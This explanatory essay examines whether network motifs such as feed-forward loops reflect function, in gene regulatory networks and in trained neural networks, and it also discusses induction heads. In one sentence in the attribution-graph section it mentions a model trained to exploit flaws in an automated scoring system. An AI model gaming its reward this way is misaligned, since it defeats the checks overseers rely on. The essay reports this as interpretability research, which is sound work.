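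Conant and Wagner's method would not detect this, because it compares the X of one loop with the X of another, but here the duplicates are the X and Y of the same loop. Degree-preserving randomisation would not remove the effect either, because duplicate regulators have no tendency to share targets in the randomised networks. The example needs a factor that regulates itself, as half the factors in the 2002 *E. coli* map do. Xiong and colleagues report that duplication has been found to enrich networks for FFLs in general, but not yet for the coherent type-1 loop.

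### Do hubs make the loops automatically?

Konagurthu and Lesk (2008), in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, proposed that motifs are a by-product of highly connected genes, or hubs. In the largest of their yeast networks, 98% of the 997 FFLs contained at least one hub, and about 80% contained exactly two. Linked hubs often share many targets, and each shared target adds an FFL, as with FNR and ArcA in *E. coli*. In the yeast network, 961 FFLs shared their X → Y edge with another FFL, using only 114 different edges between them. The other 36 each had their own, so the 997 FFLs used 150 different X → Y edges in total. Links between regulators therefore had to evolve far fewer times than there are loops.

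Konagurthu and Lesk also denied that there was an excess to explain. Their randomised versions of the *E. coli* network had 24.1 ± 12.3 FFLs, so the 40 in the real network gave a Z-score of only 1.3. Milo and colleagues had found 7 ± 3 with the same basic method. The reason for the difference is unclear, but Konagurthu and Lesk may have started from all 577 interactions, including self-regulation. If their program rewired the 58 self-regulating edges as ordinary ones, the random networks would have had more links into transcription factors and therefore more FFLs.

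Later tests by Beber, by Stivala and Lomi, and by Ginoza and Mugler all found the excess in *E. coli* again, so this part of the argument is weak. The observation about hubs is stronger but incomplete, because the hubs' degrees alone don't account for how many targets they share. Either duplication or selection could explain the sharing.

### Which motifs appear when a network has a job to do?

*Motifs emerge from function in model gene regulatory networks* (Burda, Krzywicki and colleagues, 2011) tested whether having to perform a task is enough to produce motifs. The simulated networks have 16 genes, each encoding a transcription factor, and every gene has one 12-letter binding site for each factor. Each wrong letter weakens binding about 7.4-fold (e²). At full expression, a factor occupies a site with three wrong letters about 71% of the time and a site with five only 4% of the time. A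 gene is active if at least one activator and no repressor is bound to it.

Burda and colleagues set two kinds of task. In one, the network had to be able to settle into any of several different patterns of gene expression, much as one genome supports several cell types. In the other, it had to step through a repeating cycle of patterns, as in cell division. A program changed binding sites and the signs of interactions at random, and tended to reject changes that made the network worse at its task. Burda and colleagues then deleted interactions one at a time and counted motifs only among those the task required.

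The two tasks produced different motifs. Networks with several stable patterns had many pairs of genes that activate themselves and repress each other, while networks with a cycle had many bi-fan-like patterns with at least one activation and one repression. Requiring a function can therefore favour particular wirings, even though no rule rewards the motif itself.

However, the model is a poor test of the by-product explanation. A random 12-letter site has three or fewer wrong letters only about once in 2,500 times, so chance would rarely produce even one strong interaction among the 256 possible ones. Nearly every strong interaction is there because the task needs it. Counting only the required interactions also excludes by-products.

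The match with real networks is also mixed. *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity* notes that two factors that repress each other form a stable memory in a bacterial virus and in artificial circuits, but that this pattern is uncommon in the known *E. coli* and yeast networks, so a circuit can be useful without being common. *Edge usage, motifs and regulatory logic for cell cycling genetic networks* (2013) extended the approach to the cell cycles of two yeast species. It found a few frequent networks and many rarer ones for each task, and suggested that ignoring chemistry may explain why the simulated networks lacked some features of the biological ones.

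Evolution can also preserve a function while changing the circuit that performs it. *Multiple independent evolutionary solutions to core histone gene regulation* found that different species regulate the genes for histones, the proteins around which DNA is wound, in very different ways, although the pattern of expression has stayed the same since their last common ancestor. Selection on a function therefore does not guarantee convergence on one circuit.

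### Evolution with and without selection for filtering

Xiong and colleagues simulated evolution with and without selection for the proposed function, rather than randomising a finished network. Their model includes random fluctuations in gene expression, weak binding sites, and mutations that duplicate or delete genes. Most of its rates come from yeast.

The simulations tested the standard hypothesis that the coherent type-1 FFL filters out brief signals. Each simulated cell faced two environments. In one, the signal stayed on and making an effector protein was beneficial. In the other, the signal lasted ten minutes and making the effector was harmful. A mutant replaced the current genotype if its estimated fitness was high enough. The signal could act directly on the effector gene, so to form the FFL the cell only had to evolve an AND gate and one transcription factor linking the signal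 to that gene.

The simulations fell into a high-fitness and a low-fitness group, and FFLs with an AND gate were frequent only in the high-fitness group. Xiong and colleagues then broke the AND gate by adding a binding site, so that either the signal or the transcription factor alone could switch on the effector. The cells responded slightly better to lasting signals but worse to brief ones, and their overall fitness fell.

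The three controls are the most important part of the experiment. One had no selection, another had no brief signals, and in the third the only harm from responding to a brief signal was the burden of making the protein. AND-gated FFLs evolved much less often in all three. FFLs without an AND gate did appear in the controls, but most of them disappeared when the researchers ignored the weakest binding sites. Mutation therefore created loops as by-products in this model, but rarely the kind that filters signals.

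The cells often evolved diamonds as well as FFLs when the signal could reach the effector only through other transcription factors. In a diamond, which Milo and colleagues called the bi-parallel, the signal activates two factors, and both must be present to switch on the effector. One factor breaks down faster than the other, so its level responds faster to the signal. This gives the diamond a fast and a slow path, which an FFL gets by having one path longer than the other. Diamonds evolved even more often when there were no brief external signals, apparently because they suppress the cell's own random fluctuations. FFLs did not evolve for this purpose.

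Diamonds are not overrepresented in the transcription networks of bacteria or yeast, which looks like a failed prediction. Xiong and colleagues argue that real signals are usually not transcription factors, so a map of transcription alone would omit the signal at the top of the diamond.

Other attempts to evolve motifs have had mixed results. According to Xiong and colleagues, Knabe and colleagues selected simulated networks for producing a smooth wave in response to regular pulses and did not obtain adaptive motifs. Xiong and colleagues suspect this was partly because Knabe's group did not concentrate on the fittest networks. Another study simulated networks that combined transcription with interactions between proteins, and selection for a delayed response did not produce FFLs. Two other circuits performed better even when the researchers imposed the FFL and let only its parameters evolve.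 Xiong and colleagues object that one of these circuits is essentially an FFL with an extra feedback loop, and that the other benefited from a protein that placed an unrealistically small burden on the cell.

Selection for filtering can therefore produce the coherent FFL, and in Xiong and colleagues' model it did so far more effectively than mutation alone. But they chose an environment in which brief signals were harmful, and the simulation can't show whether the ancestors of *E. coli* lived in one. It also counted how often at least one FFL evolved in a small network, not whether a large network had more FFLs than its randomised versions. The loops also helped the evolved cells switch off the effector quickly, which was useful because the cells still made some during brief signals. Xiong and colleagues had not intended to select for this.

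Experiments have shown selection acting on an existing loop in living cells. Hong, Brandt and colleagues (2018), in *An incoherent feedforward loop facilitates adaptive tuning of gene expression*, grew yeast for many generations with little ammonium. The cells repeatedly acquired mutations in GAT1, an activator that forms an incoherent FFL with the repressor DAL80 and controls a gene for taking up ammonium. The mutations weakened GAT1's binding to DNA, but because of the loop, they increased expression of the uptake gene. This is direct evidence that natural selection can adjust a loop's parameters, but it doesn't explain why the loop was there in the first place.

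### Why are some types of FFL more common than others?

An adaptive explanation should also account for the unequal numbers of the eight sign types. In *Evolvability of feed-forward loop architecture biases its abundance in transcription networks* (2012), Widder, Solé and Macía calculated how probable each possible function was for each type. The types' natural abundance correlated well with the kurtosis of these distributions, a measure of how sharply they peak. The researchers attribute the pattern to evolvability, so their explanation includes how easily a function evolves as well as how useful it is.

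Nandi, Chattopadhyay and Banik (2026), in *An information-theoretic perspective on feed-forward loop abundances in transcriptional networks*, propose that the answer lies in how the two paths of the loop interfere. They start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing the level of X reduces uncertainty about Z. For fluctuations with a normal distribution, it is

I(X;Z) = ½ log₂(variance of Z / variance of Z when X is known)

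If knowing X removes three quarters of the variance, the information is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. Nandi and colleagues compare each loop with an imaginary version in which the direct and indirect paths start from separate, independent copies of X. The difference is the interference term:

interference = information in the FFL − information with separate inputs

Under the conditions studied, the interference term is positive for coherent loops, whose paths reinforce each other, and negative for incoherent ones. With one set of hand-chosen parameters, ranking the coherent and the incoherent types by the size of this term gave much the same order as ranking them by their numbers in *E. coli*. Ranking them by total information, or by the information with separate inputs, did not.

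The hand-chosen parameters did not reproduce the different ranking in yeast, and they are doubtful for *E. coli* too. They include a loss rate for Z of 10 per minute, at which half the protein disappears in about four seconds. That rate is 20 times the highest that Nandi and colleagues allow for *E. coli* in their later calculations.

They next used an optimisation program to search for parameters that would fit each organism. The program penalised any set whose interference terms did not have roughly the same ratios as the observed abundances. For coherent loops in *E. coli*, for example, the type-1 term had to be 8 to 10 times the type-2 term and 2 to 3 times the type-3 term. The optimised rankings resemble the abundances because the search required them to, but the search does show that suitable parameters exist within the chosen limits.

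Two precautions make the result more informative than an unrestricted fit. Nandi and colleagues required the four coherent types to share one set of parameters, and did the same for the four incoherent types. They also repeated the search with total information and with the separate-input measure, and neither could consistently meet the targets. So not every measure can fit the data, though they tested only two alternatives. But the coherent and incoherent loops of the same organism received different parameters. For example, in *E. coli* with an AND gate, Y disappears ten times as fast in the incoherent loops as in the coherent ones.

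Part of the ranking may simply reflect the balance of activation and repression. Suppose that three quarters of all edges are activations and that signs are distributed at random. The coherent type-1 loop, with three activations, would then make up 0.75³, or 42%, of FFLs. Each other coherent type has two repressions and would make up less than 5%. Among the incoherent types, type 2 has three repressions and would make up under 2%, while the other three would each make up 14%. In the *E. coli* data, type 1 is indeed the most common coherent type and type 2 the rarest incoherent type. But random signs do not explain why incoherent type 1 is several times as common as incoherent types 3 and 4, which have the same mix of signs. Nandi and colleagues acknowledge that the balance of activation and repression may affect the counts, and that the abundances come from old maps.

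Even a perfect fit would not explain how the motifs evolved. Strong interference increases the information that a coherent loop transmits but reduces the information that an incoherent loop transmits. If selection favoured both type-1 loops for their interference, it must have favoured more information in one and less in the other, and the model does not link either change to an organism's survival. Nandi and colleagues do not rule out network growth, mutational bias or selection for timing. They suggest building synthetic versions of the loop types with matched protein levels and time scales, and predict that the type-1 loops will show the strongest interference. This experiment could confirm the ranking of the interference terms, but it could not show that the ranking influenced evolution.

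## Are there network motifs in trained neural networks?

Interpretability researchers borrowed the word "motif" from biology in 2020, but they did not adopt the counting that biologists used with it. In *Zoom In*, Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI describe patterns they kept finding while studying image-recognition networks by hand. They credit Nick Cammarata, one of the six, with the connection to systems biology. They thought motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, because understanding a motif makes it easier to understand every network that contains it.

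### Motifs without a null model

Most of their examples come from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Its layers are convolutional, meaning a neuron multiplies a small patch of the previous layer by a grid of weights, and the network applies the same grid at every position in the image. They name three motifs: equivariance, unioning over cases and superposition. Superposition is the overlapping of features described earlier. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, but the next layer spreads this feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

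Equivariance means that a network has several versions of one feature that differ by a regular change, such as a rotation. The standard example is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge with a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, count ten rotated versions of it in InceptionV1. In symbols, equivariance is

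f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is a patch of the image, f(x) is the list of the ten neurons' activations, and g is a rotation. Rotating the image by a tenth of a turn moves each activation to the next neuron on the list.

The weights have the same symmetry. Simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer feed the later ones through 5 × 5 grids of weights. The weights along the curve are positive if the earlier and later detectors have the same orientation and negative if they have opposite orientations. The later detector therefore fires when many short pieces of curve line up, and pieces that bend the other way suppress it. For a later detector with a different orientation, the whole arrangement of weights rotates to match.

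The example of unioning over cases is a four-layer circuit that detects dog heads. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads in separate, mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, and a final neuron responds to either orientation. The researchers were surprised that training had found this solution, because the network could have ignored orientation and responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

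Neither circuit would stand out in a motif count. In a simple layered network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so any two neurons in one layer and any two in the next form a bi-fan. Including the signs of the connections helps only a little. Both circuits contain a bi-fan in which each of two detectors excites its own successor and inhibits the other's. Two of the 2⁴ = 16 possible sign combinations fit this description, so one bi-fan in eight would have this form if the signs were random. The circuits are convincing because of what their neurons respond to and how the weights rotate, which are not part of a motif count.

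Olah, Cammarata and colleagues tested whether they were mistaken about equivariance in InceptionV1 by training another network in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor, but it learned counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including the curve detectors and a set of neurons that detect the direction of fur. This supports the view that the neurons in each InceptionV1 family are versions of one feature and don't just look alike to a person. But the experiment doesn't measure how many such families would form by chance. A null model for that would also have to account for convolution, which gives every feature a copy at every position in the image before training starts.

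The evidence for universality was weaker still, and Olah called it anecdotal. The researchers had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four types of image network (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object. Both detectors are features, but universality is also a claim about circuits. To establish that claim, Olah wrote, researchers would need to find matching features in several layers of several models and show that the same weights connect them. Correlated activations are not enough to show that features match, because a detector of fur and a detector of dogs respond to many of the same photographs. The claim was a conjecture in 2020, though researchers have since compared models more systematically.

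### A feed-forward loop in a language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a pattern that they identified as one of Alon's motifs. They studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which show the estimated influence of a model's features on one another and on its output for a single prompt.

To make one, the researchers first train a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the MLP neurons. For each prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They then estimate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, and delete the nodes and edges that contributed little to the output. They group features with related meanings into "supernodes" by hand.

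One of Lindsey and colleagues' prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote Austin. The Dallas features also have direct positive connections to the Austin features. With Dallas as X, Texas as Y and Austin as Z, this is a feed-forward loop (FFL) in which all three edges are positive. Lindsey and colleagues say it corresponds to a "coherent feedforward loop" in Alon's taxonomy.

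They tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

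These results are good evidence for the indirect path through Texas, but they don't isolate the direct path from Dallas to Austin, the edge that turns the chain into a loop. Suppressing the Dallas features affects both paths. Replacing Texas with California changes only the indirect path, and the answer changed even though the Dallas features were still active, which suggests that the direct path is weaker. However, the California features also promote Sacramento, so the direct path may still have promoted Austin, but less strongly than Sacramento was promoted. A cleaner experiment would suppress the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their normal level. If the Austin features weakened, that would show the direct path exists. Mangan and colleagues did something comparable in the galactose system when they removed a binding site for GalS and left the rest of the loop in place.

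The graph is also only a hypothesis about the model. Lindsey and colleagues warn that an indirect effect in the replacement model may not exist in the original. Their interventions also hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the results for features before that layer must agree with the direct effects in the graph. They therefore regard changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence.

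Even if the loop is real, it can't delay a response as the coherent FFL does in *E. coli*. A transformer computes its layers in a fixed order, once for each token, so both paths' contributions are already in the residual stream when it computes the Austin features, however long the paths are. These contributions add up, so the closest biological counterpart is probably the flagella loop, whose two regulators have additive effects. The loop could still act as a kind of AND gate if the Austin features needed both contributions to become active, but the interventions did not test this. The direct path may instead be just a memorised association between two Texan cities. Lindsey and colleagues describe it as a "shortcut" alongside two-step reasoning.

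Lindsey and colleagues report that features often influence a target through several paths of different lengths. In a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in an automated scoring system, features for those flaws promoted the answer "chocolate" both directly and through features for baking ingredients. This has the same form as the Dallas loop, but the two paths were weak compared with others that promoted "chocolate". Many prompts also activate features in late layers that make the most likely next word less likely, including one that makes "Austin" less likely. If the features that promote "Austin" also activate this one, they form an incoherent loop. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure.

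### Are the clear examples typical?

Some researchers interested in AI have taken Alon's textbook, *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, as a reason for optimism that trained networks can be understood. Evolution doesn't design organisms to be understood, yet the book is full of biological circuits that people can understand. Other readers objected that these examples are a biased sample, because a textbook contains the mechanisms biologists have worked out and leaves out the ones they haven't. The maps in which motifs are found may have the same bias, since complicated interactions are harder to detect than simple ones.

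Defenders of the book replied that there will be unexplained mechanisms until biology is finished, so their existence doesn't show that they are beyond understanding. Better evidence would come from failed attempts to understand a system. This is a fair answer to the claim that organisms are hopelessly opaque, but the book still selects for simple circuits, so nobody can use it to estimate what share of biological circuits are simple. A mechanism's usefulness doesn't show that people can understand it either, because natural selection would preserve a useful mechanism whether or not they could.

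Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". The Dallas graph therefore can't show how common such loops are. The failures don't show that three quarters of the model's mechanisms are unintelligible, because a failure may be due to the method instead of the model.

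Selection can be much stronger when software does the searching. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a search through 1,000 graphs based on short Wikipedia passages. A language model, GPT-5.4, rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers read the top ten and present two. In one, the prompt is about a highway that begins to follow "the North", and the model under study, Gemma-2-2B, continues with "Fork". Many features for rivers are active although the text mentions no water, so the model may already be preparing to name a river. In the other, features for several Academy Award categories are active at once before the model names one. The two graphs are useful examples, but they can't support an estimate of frequency, because nobody read the other 990. The full set of 1,000 would be much better for counting motifs.

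### How many loops does layer order produce?

Such a count would find many FFLs even if training did not favour them. The residual stream links each feature to all later layers, so every two-step path has a possible direct path beside it. The replacement model that Lindsey and colleagues used adds to this effect. Each of its features can write to all later layers, which they report makes long-range connections much more prominent.

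The effect on a motif count is easy to calculate. Take 100 features, each in its own layer, and link every earlier feature to every later one with a probability of 0.2, independently of all other links. There are 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 ways to choose three features. If all three links between them are present, they can only form an FFL, because every link runs from an earlier layer to a later one. The expected number is

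FFLs = 161,700 × 0.2³ ≈ 1,294

Suppose a researcher compares this graph with random graphs that keep the same links but point each one in a random direction. Only six of the eight ways to direct a triangle give an FFL, so the random graphs average 1,294 × 6/8 ≈ 970 FFLs, and the original seems to have about 324 too many.

This false excess would have a Z-score of about 21, compared with 10 for the FFL in *E. coli*. Two different triangles share at most one link, so knowing that one has become a feedback loop doesn't change the chance that the other has. The standard deviation is therefore √(1,294 × ¾ × ¼) ≈ 15.6. The excess in this example comes entirely from the rule that links point forwards.

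Degree-preserving randomisation only partly solves the problem. It preserves some of the layer order, because features in early layers have mostly outgoing links and features in late layers mostly incoming ones. The approximate formula used earlier for *E. coli* gives about 1,100 FFLs for the shuffled graphs, so more than half of the false excess remains. To remove the rest, the program has to reject any swap that would create a link within a layer or back to an earlier one. The randomised graphs would then have about as many FFLs as the original, and the Z-score would usually be close to zero.

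Layer order matters much less in *E. coli*, because its network is so sparse that most randomised versions have no feedback loops. Attribution graphs can be far denser, especially after researchers group features into supernodes. Suppose each supernode contains five features, and every feature in one supernode comes before every feature in the next, so that there are 25 possible links between the two. If each link exists with a probability of 0.2, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁵, or 99.6%. Almost any three supernodes would then form an FFL. Researchers ignore weak links, so their diagrams are sparser than this, but a fair comparison would have to prune and group the random graphs in the same way as the real ones.

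*Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, an unreviewed forum post from February 2026 that the forum rejected as machine-assisted, reports an average Z-score of 25.7 for the feed-forward loop (FFL) in 99 attribution graphs. It also reports fewer cycles in these graphs than in the randomised ones. That would be impossible if the randomised graphs had kept the layer order, because they would then have no cycles.

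### Counting before and after training

Another approach is to count motifs in the same network before and after training. Any pattern the architecture alone produces should appear in both counts.

*Self-organization of feedforward structure and entrainment in excitatory neural networks* (2008) made this comparison for 100 simulated neurons that communicate by brief pulses, as real neurons do. The learning rule strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. The network started as a random directed graph, and all 13 connected three-node patterns had Z-scores of about zero. After learning, feed-forward patterns were significantly more common than in random networks, and the other patterns were either rarer or not significantly different.

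Learning clearly produced network motifs here in the statistical sense, but this doesn't show that the individual loops do anything useful. The rule keeps connections that agree with the order in which neurons fire, so it tends to arrange the whole network in that order. The 100-feature example shows that an overall order is enough to produce an excess of FFLs. The random networks also matched the real one only in average degree, so they wouldn't correct for any hubs that formed during learning.

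Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, studied a more usual kind of artificial network, with four layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 neurons. They trained it to sort artificial data into four classes, using one data set structured as a branching tree and another made up of separate clusters. The tasks were easy, and the network soon reached 100% accuracy on its training data.

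This network cannot contain an FFL, because its links join only neighbouring layers and the loop's direct edge would have to skip a layer. Zambra and colleagues therefore looked at patterns of four and six neurons. Two four-node patterns stood out in every version of the experiment. One was the diamond, in which one neuron acts on two others that both act on a fourth. Both patterns are also common in the signalling networks of cells, where proteins activate one another in successive layers. Zambra and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of network might process information in similar ways.

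The layers alone may explain much of this. If every possible link is present, the network contains 62,500 diamonds before it has learned anything:

31 × 190 × 10 + 20 × 45 × 4 = 62,500

Here 190 and 45 are the numbers of ways to choose two middle neurons from layers of 20 and 10 neurons. A shuffle that let links skip layers would break up many of these diamonds, making them look like motifs. A shuffle that kept every link between the same two layers couldn't change the fully connected network, since every permitted link already exists, so the Z-score would be undefined. All the information about learning therefore has to come from the weights. Zambra and colleagues sorted the weights into four groups: close to zero (no link), strongly positive, strongly negative, and mildly positive or negative. They set the boundaries between groups by rules of thumb, and other boundaries could give other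 motifs.

The counts before training support the same conclusion. Zambra and colleagues tried three methods of choosing the random starting weights, and with two of them the same two patterns were already the most significant before training. The network also learned faster with these two methods, and the researchers suggested that the motifs gave it a useful start. But both methods produced larger weights than the third, which could equally explain the faster learning.

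Zambra and colleagues acknowledge that the layered design may have produced some of their motifs. They propose starting a network with the patterns that are normally rarest and checking whether training replaces them with the usual motifs. That would be a much stronger test of whether learning favours a motif. The six-node results are another reason for caution, because the most common six-node patterns had no clear relationship to the four-node ones.

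### Testing motifs by building them in

Researchers can also choose a network's wiring themselves and measure what the network can learn. This tests whether a motif is useful, but not whether ordinary training would produce it.

Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, did this for every possible wiring of three or four neurons. The networks are recurrent, meaning connections can form loops. The input sets each neuron's initial state, the neurons update one another three times, and a separate output neuron reads the result. Each network is trained to compute a Boolean function, which assigns 0 or 1 to each possible input of zeros and ones. Four neurons allow 4,096 wirings and 65,536 functions, so there were more than 268 million combinations to train, each from ten random starting points.

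Most wirings could compute very few of the functions exactly. The number of connections poorly predicted how many functions a network could learn, but the counts of the 16 three-node types (the 13 connected ones and three others) predicted it almost perfectly. Three numbers predicted it nearly as well: the number of connections, the number of pairs of neurons that connect in both directions, and the number of three-neuron cycles. The cycles distinguished the best networks, and the FFL had no comparable role.

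The near-perfect prediction is less impressive than it sounds. A four-neuron network has only four sets of three neurons, so the counts nearly describe its entire wiring. The 4,096 wirings also reduce to only 218 if the neurons' labels are ignored. Talpir and Schneidman fitted their predictor to a random half of the networks and tested it on the other half. Unless they kept relabelled copies in the same half, most of the wirings in the test half were relabelled copies of ones used for fitting.

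The importance of cycles also follows partly from the rules of the experiment. A neuron has no connection to itself, so it doesn't retain its previous state. After three updates, the output can therefore depend on the input only through paths of exactly three steps. An acyclic network of three neurons, such as the FFL, has no path longer than two steps, so it can compute only the two constant functions, whatever its weights. An acyclic network of four neurons has at most one path of three steps, so its output can depend on at most one input.

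Talpir and Schneidman made more informative comparisons using larger networks, with ten input neurons and others that received no input directly. Acyclic networks did worse than random ones with the same density of connections, even when the inputs had many outgoing connections to help their signals spread. Adding three-neuron cycles improved sparse random networks. The researchers suggest that cycles act as a short-term memory. This is plausible and agrees with the biology, in which a circuit needs feedback to remember a past signal.

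A transformer has less need for such a memory while it processes a token, because the residual stream carries earlier results forward automatically. Its layers also contain no cycles, so the patterns that mattered most in this experiment can't occur there. The result is more relevant to brains and recurrent networks than to transformers.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared coherent and incoherent three-node loops in *Leveraging network motifs to improve artificial neural networks*. They analysed 882,000 motifs and ran 97,240 training experiments on networks with fixed wiring. During training, networks with coherent loops tended to move towards regions where the output changes steeply. Networks with incoherent loops avoided these regions, adapted more steadily and were more robust to noise, both in standard learning tasks and in biological, chemical and medical applications.

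This is evidence that the signs of a loop can affect how well an artificial network learns, much as they affect the timing of a response in *E. coli*. But trained networks won't necessarily contain more incoherent loops. Ordinary training changes the weights, not the architecture, so a useful loop can become more common only if training makes some weights negligible or changes their signs. To test whether this happens, researchers would have to count coherent and incoherent loops in a network before and after training, and compare both counts with those in random networks that have the same layers and the same balance of positive and negative weights.

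## What is an induction head, and what does it do?

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A B and later A again, the head finds the B that followed the earlier A and makes the model more likely to predict B next. Induction heads are probably the best-studied recurring component of language models, as the feed-forward loop (FFL) is among network motifs. Both raise the question of whether a recurring pattern has a fixed function. There is strong evidence that induction heads copy repeated sequences, but researchers disagree about how much they contribute to in-context learning in general. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions without changing its weights.

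### How two heads continue a sequence

Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in small transformers that have only attention layers. A head first computes a score for each pair of positions:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual streams at the two positions, and W_QK is the head's query-key matrix. It is the product of two matrices, one that turns xᵢ into a "query" and one that turns xⱼ into a "key". The score is high when the query and the key match. The head then converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1:

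Aᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sᵢₖ)

The sum runs over position i and all earlier positions. The W in the earlier formula for a head's output is the output-value matrix, W_OV, which determines what the head copies.

A single head cannot continue the sequence A B C A by this method. To predict B, the last position has to attend to position 2, but the vector for B contains no information about the token before it. Two heads in different layers can solve the problem:

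1. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2, it adds the information "the token before me was A" to the residual stream.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the A at position 4. This query matches the key at position 2, which now contains the information about the earlier A.
3. The induction head copies B from position 2 and raises its score as the next token.

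Let a and b be the vectors for the two tokens, and let P be the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. The stream at position 2 is then b + Pa, and the part of the score that matters is

s₄₂ ≈ aᵀ W_QK P a

Elhage and colleagues call this key composition, because the output of one head becomes part of the key of another. The product W_QK P must give a high score whenever it compares any token with itself. The head therefore doesn't need to store a list of word pairs, and it can complete pairs that never occurred in training.

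Suppose s₄₂ is 5 and the scores for the other three positions are 0. Position 2 then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98% of the attention. With the same scores in a text of 500 tokens, the matching position would receive only 23%, so a match needs a higher score in a long text to receive the same share. Longer contexts also slow the formation of induction heads during training, according to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025).

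Elhage and colleagues checked their account in two ways. First, they examined the eigenvalues of the heads' matrices. A matrix that tends to match a token to itself or copy it has mostly positive eigenvalues, while random matrices have equal numbers of positive and negative ones. The induction heads' eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive. Second, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics were no help. The heads still attended to the right tokens.

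As usual in a transformer, this circuit forms an FFL, because the token vectors reach the induction head both directly and through the previous-token head. Not all induction heads have this wiring. In GPT-2, researchers have seen evidence of heads that produce the same behavior by finding the position of the earlier A and then attending to the next position.

### Evidence from 34 models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, could not read the mechanism from the weights of large models, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). They proposed that such heads, including ones that match similar rather than identical tokens, might account for most in-context learning in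 large models. They measured in-context learning as

score = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

where the loss is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The score is positive if predictions improve as the text gets longer.

The 34 models ranged from one-layer transformers to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

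This coincidence doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement, since other mechanisms could have formed at the same time. Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, and models trained on the same data set saw the same examples in the same order. The timing is also less certain for the larger models. The researchers saved these models at doubling intervals, so at most one saved version of each falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

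Olsson and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing the architecture so that each head could mix the key at one position with the key at the position before it, which removes the need for a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. So, at least in small models, making it easier for heads to match on the preceding token is enough to produce in-context learning or make it appear earlier.

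They also carried out more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning, as they measured it, seemed to come from induction heads. They had no ablations for the larger models, because the cost of a full set grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.33. A model 1,000 times larger would cost about 10,000 times as much to test. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

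| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models was the boldest, and it therefore had the weakest support. Olsson and colleagues added examples from their 13-billion-parameter model to make the claim more plausible. One induction head also helped translate between English, French and German. Another attended to earlier lines that followed the same template as the current one, and put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. These heads can evidently do more than copy random tokens, but we can't tell from a few selected examples what share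 of in-context learning they account for.

Later experiments support the narrower claim about copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found a head with a prefix-matching score of at least 0.869 in each of eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 expected for a random head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all the induction heads in three models that were predicting patterns in synthetic token sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and dropped sharply but stayed above chance in the 3-billion-parameter model. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

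Even copying doesn't depend on attention alone. In the smallest model in *Reading Without a Reader*, with 70 million parameters, removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

### Do induction heads drive few-shot learning?

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several solved examples of a task and the model has to solve another. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo", which it cannot copy from the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) studied heads whose outputs encode the task. The sum of their average outputs is called a function vector, and inserting it into a model can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

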